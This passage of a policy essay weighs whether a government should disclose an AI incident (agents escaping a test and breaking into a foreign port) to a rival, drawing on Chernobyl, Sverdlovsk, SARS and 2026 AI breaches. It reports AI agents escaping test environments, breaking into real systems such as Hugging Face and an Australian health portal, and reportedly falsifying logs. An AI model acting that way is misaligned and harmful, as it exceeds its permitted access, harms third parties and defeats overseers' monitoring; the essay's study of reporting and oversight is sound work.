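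China's handling of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) shows that an outbreak can become known even when a government hides it. Health officials in Guangdong told the ministry in Beijing about unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, but China didn't report them to the WHO until early February. By then, according to the Transparency Policy Project, millions of phone and internet messages had spread the news and prompted the WHO to ask questions. The project says a lack of reliable information fed public fear, which contributed to economic costs of about $40 billion. Nobody can say how much of that an earlier report would have saved. But the secret lasted only about three months in a country with a controlled press, which suggests that c isn't negligible in China either.

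Countries that promptly reported disease outbreaks have sometimes suffered large economic losses as a result. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food products. Malani and Laxminarayan put the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* describes states that ignored a duty to notify the WHO within 24 hours and justified this by citing what had happened to countries that reported earlier.

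South Africa had a similar experience in 2021. Scientists there and in Botswana identified a new coronavirus variant, and South Africa's government reported it to the WHO on 24 November. The next day Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, and from 29 November the United States barred most foreign travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Britain lifted its restrictions after about three weeks, and the United States followed at the end of December.

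Omicron counts against the claim that admitting an incident harms a state less than hiding it. South Africa's report brought travel bans within a day and very little help, and neighbours that had reported nothing suffered as well. It is less clear what South Africa would have gained by staying silent. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the South African report, so the world would soon have learned of Omicron anyway. Other governments might then have imposed the same bans on southern Africa and also accused South Africa of concealment. Still, an official in A who remembered Omicron could reasonably expect the punishment to come first and any credit for honesty much later.

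### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

Two Soviet accidents stayed secret for very different lengths of time. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radiation that hadn't come from Forsmark. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet state media admitted the accident in a few sentences. The Soviet Union had hidden it for less than three days. Within five months, states had adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents.

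The causes stayed hidden for longer. Soviet experts gave a detailed account in Vienna that August, but they blamed the operators far more than the reactor's design, and it was not until 1992 that an international review put more of the blame on the design. Earlier secrecy had also left Chernobyl more vulnerable to an accident. In 1975 part of the core of a similar reactor near Leningrad had melted, and Soviet authorities kept this so quiet that operators at other plants learned little from it. A could also hide the cause of its incident, even if it reported the port break-in promptly, by saying nothing about the flaw that let the agents out.

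In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The laboratory belonged to a biological weapons programme that an international treaty prohibited. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The US government voiced its suspicions publicly within a year but couldn't prove them. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists in 1988, some found it plausible. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Two years later *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

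Concealment worked for the Soviet leadership in one important sense, because it let an illegal programme continue through the 1980s. An honest report in 1979 would have revealed the programme and brought enormous pressure to close it. A government that expected an AI race to end within a few years would need to keep its secret for much less than the thirteen years the Soviet one lasted.

The port break-in resembles both accidents. As at Chernobyl, the evidence crossed a border, and it is now on servers that A doesn't control. But radiation monitors run all the time, and the mix of radioactive substances in the air pointed to a damaged reactor. A server log may show only that an intruder used a valid password, as an ordinary criminal would. A could get away with blaming hackers for years, much as the Soviet Union did with blaming contaminated meat for the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

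An incident that stays within A's borders looks more like Sverdlovsk, especially if it happens in a military laboratory. Private companies find it harder to keep such a secret, because engineers change jobs, outside firms run some of the tests and investors ask questions. An American official should therefore probably expect a higher chance of exposure than a Chinese official, whose government has more control over the press and companies. If both used the 31 per cent threshold, the American might report an incident that the Chinese official would hide. Either government could reduce the chance of exposure by moving its most advanced work into secret state facilities.

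### Two late disclosures in 2026

The AI cases closest to concealment come from companies. On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents obtained non-public statistics from a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its training records after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly available email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was twelve weeks after the breach and ten to forty days after OpenAI discovered it.

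The public heard about the breach from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, at the United Nations on 23 September. OpenAI apologised six days later for the incident and its response, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information".

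By then the Australian government had set up a taskforce, started examining whether the breach was illegal and begun considering a mandatory reporting scheme, which OpenAI said it would welcome. It is hard to tell how much of this the delay caused, because a breach of Medicare would have alarmed Australians even if OpenAI had admitted it promptly. But Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay itself, and Kwon called the company's response "not good enough". Openness seems to have helped after the breach became public. Xinhua reports that Albanese described OpenAI as very constructive and open in its dealings with the government since then.

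Information Age reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. The agency running the government system hadn't noticed for almost three months that an agent had been inside it. That suggests the victim of an intrusion is fairly unlikely to expose it. But OpenAI found the breach only because a different incident had led it to search its records, so a secret that looks safe today may come out when another incident prompts a search.

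In May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a test conducted by the cybersecurity firm Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that in one case, the test involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to the real company's service. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July. Google confirmed them publicly about seven weeks later, on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had published the story.

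Google said that it had notified the authorities and hadn't needed to make a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage. The immediate harm to Google from waiting appears to have been some unflattering headlines and the loss of any chance to present the facts first.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed incidents connected with Irregular's tests. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, people should then have grown suspicious of any other developer whose models Irregular had tested, and Google should have come forward to avoid that suspicion, but it didn't. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Gemini had been affected too, which is the situation Dye described, until a newspaper settled the question.

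Neither delay led to anything close to the six-month pause in the calculation, but companies made both decisions, and they mainly risked their reputation, new regulation and legal trouble. OpenAI was also writing to an agency of a friendly government, which had little reason to suspect an American attack, whereas A's ministry would have to tell a rival that A's agents had been inside the rival's port.

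## The argument that a report can be kept apart from a pause

Both arguments so far assume that any report carries the risk of a pause. A third view holds that the two governments can remove most of that risk by how they set up their communication line. If a report goes to a few technical officials who keep it confidential, and neither side may respond by demanding that work stop, A can warn B about the port while A's companies keep working.

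This view concerns q, the chance in the official's formula that a report brings a pause. It was about 0.5 when each of the three steps leading to a pause had a probability of 0.8. Suppose a promise of confidentiality cuts the probability of the first step, that the news gets out, to 0.2. Then q is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.13, and the expected loss of lead from reporting falls from 1.2 months to 0.3. Hiding the break-in would then have a greater expected loss than reporting it if the chance of exposure were above 8 per cent, down from 31 per cent before.

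### A channel that only carries messages

In 2026, after the Beijing summit in May, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a voluntary channel that would only carry information. The channel, described in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, would impose no enforceable commitments and give neither country an advantage over the other. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because they think "reporting" suggests regulation.

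Using the line would not commit A to anything, so B could not claim that A had accepted a duty to stop. B has no power to halt work in A anyway, so it matters more that the line connects only two countries. Fewer people would read the message, and a third government that wanted a say over AI could not cite a notice it had never seen.

The line would carry technical facts and exclude arguments over blame, intelligence and AI policy. A's message about the port could list the servers, the times and the passwords the agents used, without discussing whether the company had been careless. If the message leaked, it would give A's legislators less reason to demand a pause than a full confession would, although the break-in alone might be reason enough. The limit also protects A's lead directly, because A can tell B how to find the agents' traces without revealing how the company trained them.

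Elmgren and Koh also want the two sides to use the line regularly between emergencies. Their reason is to keep it working, but regular use would also make each notice less newsworthy. If A and B exchange messages every month, a leak that A sent one would reveal very little.

Whether the messages stay technical depends on who reads them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that when the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts, Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with specialists on both sides. The State Department would work with the US government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there.

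Their seven principles do not include confidentiality, although the calculation above depends on it. A short policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, recommends that reports be confidential, voluntary and non-punitive.

People won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it, which is a good reason to keep punishment out of a reporting system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They found that few reporting systems manage both to teach safety lessons and to hold people responsible, since the two aims often require opposite designs. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences and removes their names before sharing the reports. Governments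 can't have that anonymity on a line between two countries, because the one receiving a report will always know that the other sent it.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep bargaining out of the whole US–China dialogue. Each side would describe its tests and safeguards, and neither would make its restraint conditional on the other's. This should suit both governments. Trump opposes anything that would slow American companies, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, the Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong supports an exchange on incident reporting, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone.

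However, a ban on bargaining would stop A from asking for a joint pause in return for its warning, even though a joint pause would not reduce A's lead. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides had built some trust. Their approach protects A from a one-sided halt, but it makes a joint one harder to arrange when an incident has just given both sides a reason for it.

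### A standing dialogue

Another IAPS proposal, from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would create a permanent forum with four functions:

1. agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules;
3. setting procedures for notification;
4. consulting each other after an incident and reviewing it.

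The proposal is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists would sit in separate military and civilian groups.

Definitions, regular exchanges and set procedures would make a report more routine. A's ministry would send one because an event met written criteria, so B could not take it as a sign that A was unusually frightened.

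The review after an incident might still lead to a request for a pause. B's experts would want to know whether A had fixed the fault and whether the agents were running again, and if the answers were unsatisfactory, they would ask A to keep the agents switched off. But a review could also help A, because evidence of a successful repair would help it answer legislators at home who want a longer halt.

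### Agreeing on what to report

Triolo's two preconditions for the channel were domestic reporting duties and an agreed threshold. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped and that this could cause confusion. They would start the channel anyway, because AI is advancing quickly and waiting for mature reporting systems may take too long.

Their definition of an AI incident would probably exclude the port break-in, because it covers only events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response, and the break-in involved a few copied files. The policy memo sets much lower thresholds: serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour. The agents were in the port's servers over a weekend, so A would probably be expected to send a summary within 48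 hours, covering the failure, its effects and whether the company had contained it.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed a more detailed test. It applies eight criteria in order to sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that need only an alert and those that need no international response. Three kinds of event go straight to the top group before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are removed from its developer's systems, or a developer loses control of an AI system. The researchers borrowed this idea from the WHO's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

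The port agents had escaped from their test environment, so A could hardly deny that the company had lost control of them for a time. Still, the answer depends on who applies the test. The researchers tried it on ten cases and acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. In one case, which they listed under loss of control, an AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. They judged that it warranted only an alert.

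Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their test because officials can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident. Elmgren and Koh would exclude incidents that are clearly hostile acts by a state, so it is unclear what B should do with a message about an intrusion it suspects was deliberate. Leaving intent out seems better in the port case, since A can then send the facts at once and argue about motives later. Even incidents in the top group of Gomez and colleagues' test require only coordination between countries, not a pause.

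### The nuclear convention of 1986

Governments have already accepted a duty to report accidents that carries no duty to stop. Under the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which followed Chernobyl, a state must report an accident that meets three conditions:

- It involves a reactor, a nuclear fuel plant, radioactive waste, the transport or storage of fuel or waste, or radioactive isotopes for uses such as medicine, research and powering spacecraft.
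- It releases radioactive material or is likely to.
- The release has crossed a border, or may do so, and could matter for safety in another country.

The duty extends to accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

The government must notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith", giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact place of the accident. It must then promptly send information about the facility, the cause, the release, the weather, its radiation measurements and any protective measures outside the site. It only has to supply what it knows at the time, but must add to it later. The government therefore cannot justify silence by saying that its investigation is unfinished, which is roughly the excuse OpenAI gave after the Medicare breach.

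The convention does not require the reporting state to shut down a reactor or entitle other states to demand a shutdown. It also sets no penalty for failing to report. States in a dispute must consult each other and can then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both arbitration and the court when it joins.

The convention offers less support for confidential reports. A state can supply details in confidence, which limits how others may use them. But the IAEA must immediately pass the notification itself to all its member states, so the accident becomes widely known. If an AI agreement worked the same way, A would have to report the port break-in, because the agents had crossed the border, and A's legislature would soon hear of it.

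Nuclear weapons are not on the list. States "may notify" other accidents, so reporting one that involves a weapon is voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers have all said they would do so. The exemption depends on what the object is, regardless of who owns it. A reactor counts "wherever located", so a submarine's reactor is included, and the Windscale reactors would have been too, even though they made plutonium for bombs.

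That line is harder to draw for AI. A warhead and a power station are different objects, but the same frontier model can write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in an enemy's network. The port agents' ability to get into foreign servers is militarily useful. If an agreement exempted every model of military value, it would exempt every frontier model, and governments would have little left to report.

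An agreement could exempt military uses instead. A would then have to report the port break-in, because a company was conducting its own test. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems only if their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. But a government could evade such a rule by moving risky tests into a defence laboratory. Gomez and colleagues' framework follows the exclusions in existing laws, so its second criterion excluded their case about the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets.

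A general military exemption would also exclude the accidents most likely to start a war. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed these separately in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggests an AI version of this agreement. Such an agreement could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, from which a rival would learn a good deal about A's lead. A's official would much more readily accept a narrow duty to report agents that had strayed into B's military networks, because A would badly want B to know they were not an attack.

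### Duties on companies

If the law required companies to report incidents, the ministry could no longer use ignorance as an excuse. If it also required the ministry to pass certain incidents on to B, the official could tell critics at home that the report was compulsory. Sending it would then not show what the official thought about the race.

American law does not yet reliably require even a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, asked whether the law required OpenAI to disclose its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The lowest threshold is a bodily injury,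 and the highest is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did limited financial harm.

The fourth kind requires no harm but has three other conditions. First, the model must deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their activity. Later reports that the agents falsified logs make this condition easier to satisfy. Second, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition was arguably met too, since the test measured hacking skill and nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company. Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted this condition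 most, because the break-in was so far from mass injury or destruction.

They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack, and that a compulsory report would have required little more than a date and a brief summary. If A were the United States, the company in the port case could make much the same argument for not reporting. Arnold and Llerena would extend the duty to unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later, with clear rules to keep its secrets confidential. They would make reporting less burdensome at home too, so that governments could ask for more of it.

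California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. California may pass a report to the federal government, but no state law can require the federal government to tell the Chinese government.

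No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, according to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Bills that would create such a duty have stalled in Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group on AI, has since called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the news from Axios, mentions no means of enforcement. Some companies report incidents anyway. Anthropic, for example, told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website.

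The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident nearly always requires harm to have occurred. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines, including five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. Because American companies sell their models in Europe, EU officials could learn of an incident that the US government would prefer to keep quiet. The Act also lets these officials share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements.

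China's deadlines are much shorter. Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* describes September 2025 rules that give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a significant incident, bodies attached to central and state organs two hours, and other network operators four. If B were China and the port counted as critical infrastructure, the authorities should hear of the break-in within an hour after the port operator notices it.

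The Chinese rules may be less useful if the agents are Chinese and the port is foreign. They define an incident partly by its harm to China's state, society or economy, so the company responsible might have nothing to report. China also divides oversight of AI among several agencies. The Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that have no authority to inspect a company's internal logs. So a Chinese ministry might have great power over the company and still struggle to find out what the company's agents had done.

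### Leaks, silence and unanswered calls

B could leak A's confidential report to embarrass A. A's legislators would then learn that A's agents had broken into a foreign port and that their own government had told a rival before it told them. Robin Cook made a similar complaint about Windscale, even though the foreigners in that case were allies.

The legislators might be as angry about a leaked report as about a cover-up. A leak would then lose A the same 3.84 months of lead as exposure did in the earlier example. With a 20 per cent chance of a leak, the expected loss from the confidential report would be 0.77 months. If the chance was above 31 per cent, the expected loss would exceed the 1.2 months that the official originally feared, and the promise of confidentiality would have made things worse.

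The ministry could reduce this danger by briefing a few legislators in confidence before it writes to B. B also has some reason to keep the secret, since it will want A to do the same when B's own agents escape. But B is least likely to keep it in a close race, when it would gain most from a pause in A.

States might also use a voluntary line only for trivial reports, as Dye's model would predict. A promise of no consequences doesn't solve this problem, because B still learns that A's safeguards failed.

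The regular exchanges that Elmgren and Koh want could help. If every monthly message had to state that the sender knew of no unreported incident, A could hide the port break-in only by lying in writing, and B might later prove the lie. A treaty could make reports compulsory, but the 1986 convention has no penalty for failing to report, and a government that feared losing its lead would be less willing to sign a stricter one.

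Existing US–China lines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. A separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. In 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the maritime talks on which Godek and Elmgren would model their forum.

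In 2023, a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on the military line. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. China said the balloon was a civilian craft that had blown off course, but it did not use the line to explain this.

Ruhl gives a more encouraging example from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an imminent US attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl also notes that most crisis communications are classified, so other successes may not be public.

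Elmgren and Koh hope that a civilian line would be less vulnerable to political quarrels, though they admit that no US–China channel is immune. An incident report also requires less of the recipient than a telephone call. A's ministry could send the technical details in writing, and B's engineers could use them even if nobody in B's government was willing to talk. But the bombing in 1999 and the collision in 2001 both killed Chinese citizens, and Beijing was reluctant to hear an American explanation. If A's agents had shut down the port and someone had died, B might be just as reluctant to accept A's account.

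## Whether admitted incidents have led to pauses

The official in A guessed that reporting the port break-in would have about a 50% chance of bringing a pause. No state has publicly tested that guess by sending such a report. But American AI companies disclosed several similar break-ins in 2026 and stopped some of their work. Governments also halted nuclear tests and virus research after accidents that they had at least partly admitted. For each case we can ask who stopped, how much, and whether they stopped because the incident had become known.

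### Company pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

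OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, and then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The run restarted on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

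OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. On 27 July it tried to contact the three organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. It disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

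Anthropic also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by the end of August the company had restarted most of that training and was again letting outside partners run hacking tests, under stricter rules. The post also describes a month-long freeze on changes to the company's training environments and the transfer of about 150 engineers to security and related work. Both began in April, so the July disclosures can't have caused them.

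OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company restarted on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses AI model training after agents probe government websites* (2026) links the pause to agents' unexpected behaviour on US federal websites, so more than one incident may have contributed.

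### Discovery or admission

These pauses are evidence about q only if the admissions caused them. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests four days before it told the victims and a week before it told the public. OpenAI restricted its research systems immediately after the attack. Both companies had found that their test environments leaked, and continuing would have been reckless whether or not anyone else knew. The company in the port case also shut its agents down before it called the ministry, so keeping the incident secret could not have prevented that halt.

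Publicity may nevertheless have made the pauses longer or broader. OpenAI announced its two-week pause four weeks after admitting the attack, by which time journalists, legislators and outside safety researchers were watching the company. We can't tell how soon it would have restarted without that attention.

The August pause also had a cause unrelated to any admission. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, and it gave this as a separate reason for slowing down. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company would have needed stronger safeguards for such a model even if there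 had been no incident that summer.

In the clearest case of an admission causing a pause, a competitor paused. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and on 23 July Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests because of what it found when it checked. The official in A assumed that B would carry on, but a report might slow B's companies too if it led them to check their test environments. However, Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, and Anthropic's halt did not affect training. A Chinese company warned through Beijing might fix the fault more quietly and without stopping anything.

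These pauses were much shorter than the three months in the official's calculation. If we put in half a month and leave the other numbers alone, the expected cost of a report is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 months,

or about six days. Even this treats one company as the whole national programme, though its American competitors were free to keep training.

The companies' later changes may delay them more than the pauses did. OpenAI wrote that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that new requirements for evidence of safety were slowing the company's releases. OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved in late September. This kind of slowdown has no end date, so the official's formula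 leaves it out.

The companies avoid talking about stopping. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that they had all settled on the milder word "pacing". On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. The summer's incidents had made slowing down more popular, but none of them led directly to the delay. Amodei still opposed the kind of pause that the official in A fears. KTVU quotes his essay as saying that a halt to AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

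### What governments have ordered

The US government came closest to ordering a pause before the Hugging Face attack. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including, DW reports, Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic then switched the models off for every customer. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after what the Commerce Secretary called two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

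No admitted incident prompted this order. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable's use for hacking, a problem Anthropic considered narrow. The order stopped only the use of two models, and Anthropic remained free to train their successors. Still, an administration that dislikes anything that slows the industry had made a leading American company withdraw its best products for more than two weeks. Because the order was meant to keep foreigners away from the models, officials could see it as protecting the American lead.

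Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). This was a request, and it again concerned release rather than training.

The federal response to the July attack was milder than the June order. Trump still refused to slow the industry down. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and the Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police".

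The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. But Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it is poor evidence that admitting an incident leads regulators to investigate.

Some members of Congress have gone further than the administration. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In November, Representative Ansari called for an urgent pause. Representative Lieu's office republished an article about lawmakers' demands for action after the summer's security incidents and about one bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

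As of December 2026, no government has publicly ordered a pause in training frontier models, and no international agreement requires one. In the United States, a series of public admissions led to criticism, inquiries and a voluntary accord, and the president refused to go further. The official's third assumption, that pressure will produce a pause, therefore looks too pessimistic for a country with a similar government. But the incidents did limited damage, and a president could find it much harder to refuse if an AI agent had shut down a hospital and patients had died. We also have almost no evidence of how Beijing would react to an admission by a Chinese company.

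### Public opinion

Americans leaned towards caution before any of these incidents. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed them for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. Most respondents also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

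Accepting somewhat slower progress for safety is very different from supporting a halt while China continues, so legislators who wanted a pause could cite the first result and a president who didn't could cite the second. We also can't tell from the survey whether the break-ins of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how talk of a race with China affects Americans' views, though they didn't ask about a pause. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people mildly agreed with both. Respondents who had first read a passage about the dangers of an arms race agreed more strongly with cooperating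 than with investing. A legislature that hears about both an AI accident and a Chinese rival might therefore prefer a joint halt to a one-sided one. But people answered in 2018, when both the technology and the rivalry seemed less urgent.

### Castle Bravo and the test moratorium

The most important pause in an arms race to follow an accident began more than four years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

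The US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for developing nuclear weapons, was slow to admit what had happened. It first commented publicly on the islanders on 11 March, after an Ohio newspaper had printed a serviceman's letter about their evacuation. It said that a "routine atomic test" had unexpectedly exposed 236 islanders and 28 Americans to some radioactivity, and that all were well. Many of the islanders later developed burns and lost hair.

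The *Lucky Dragon* reached port on 14 March, and the Japanese press had the story within two days. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested in public that the boat had been inside the danger zone, and told Eisenhower's press secretary in private that it was a "Red spy outfit". American officials wouldn't tell the crew's doctors exactly what the ash contained, because its composition could reveal how the bomb worked. The commission waited until February 1955 to publish the size of the dangerously contaminated area, about 18,000 square kilometres.

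The first demands for a halt came from abroad. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing in April 1954, and about 30 million people in Japan eventually signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's advisers considered a moratorium that spring and rejected it in June. They doubted they could detect secret Soviet tests, and feared American weapons would stop improving while Soviet ones caught up. Later opponents of a halt added that the weapons laboratories would lose their best scientists. In 1957 the physicist Edward Teller and two colleagues used the harm done by earlier tests as a reason to hold more, telling Eisenhower that a few more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with very little fallout.

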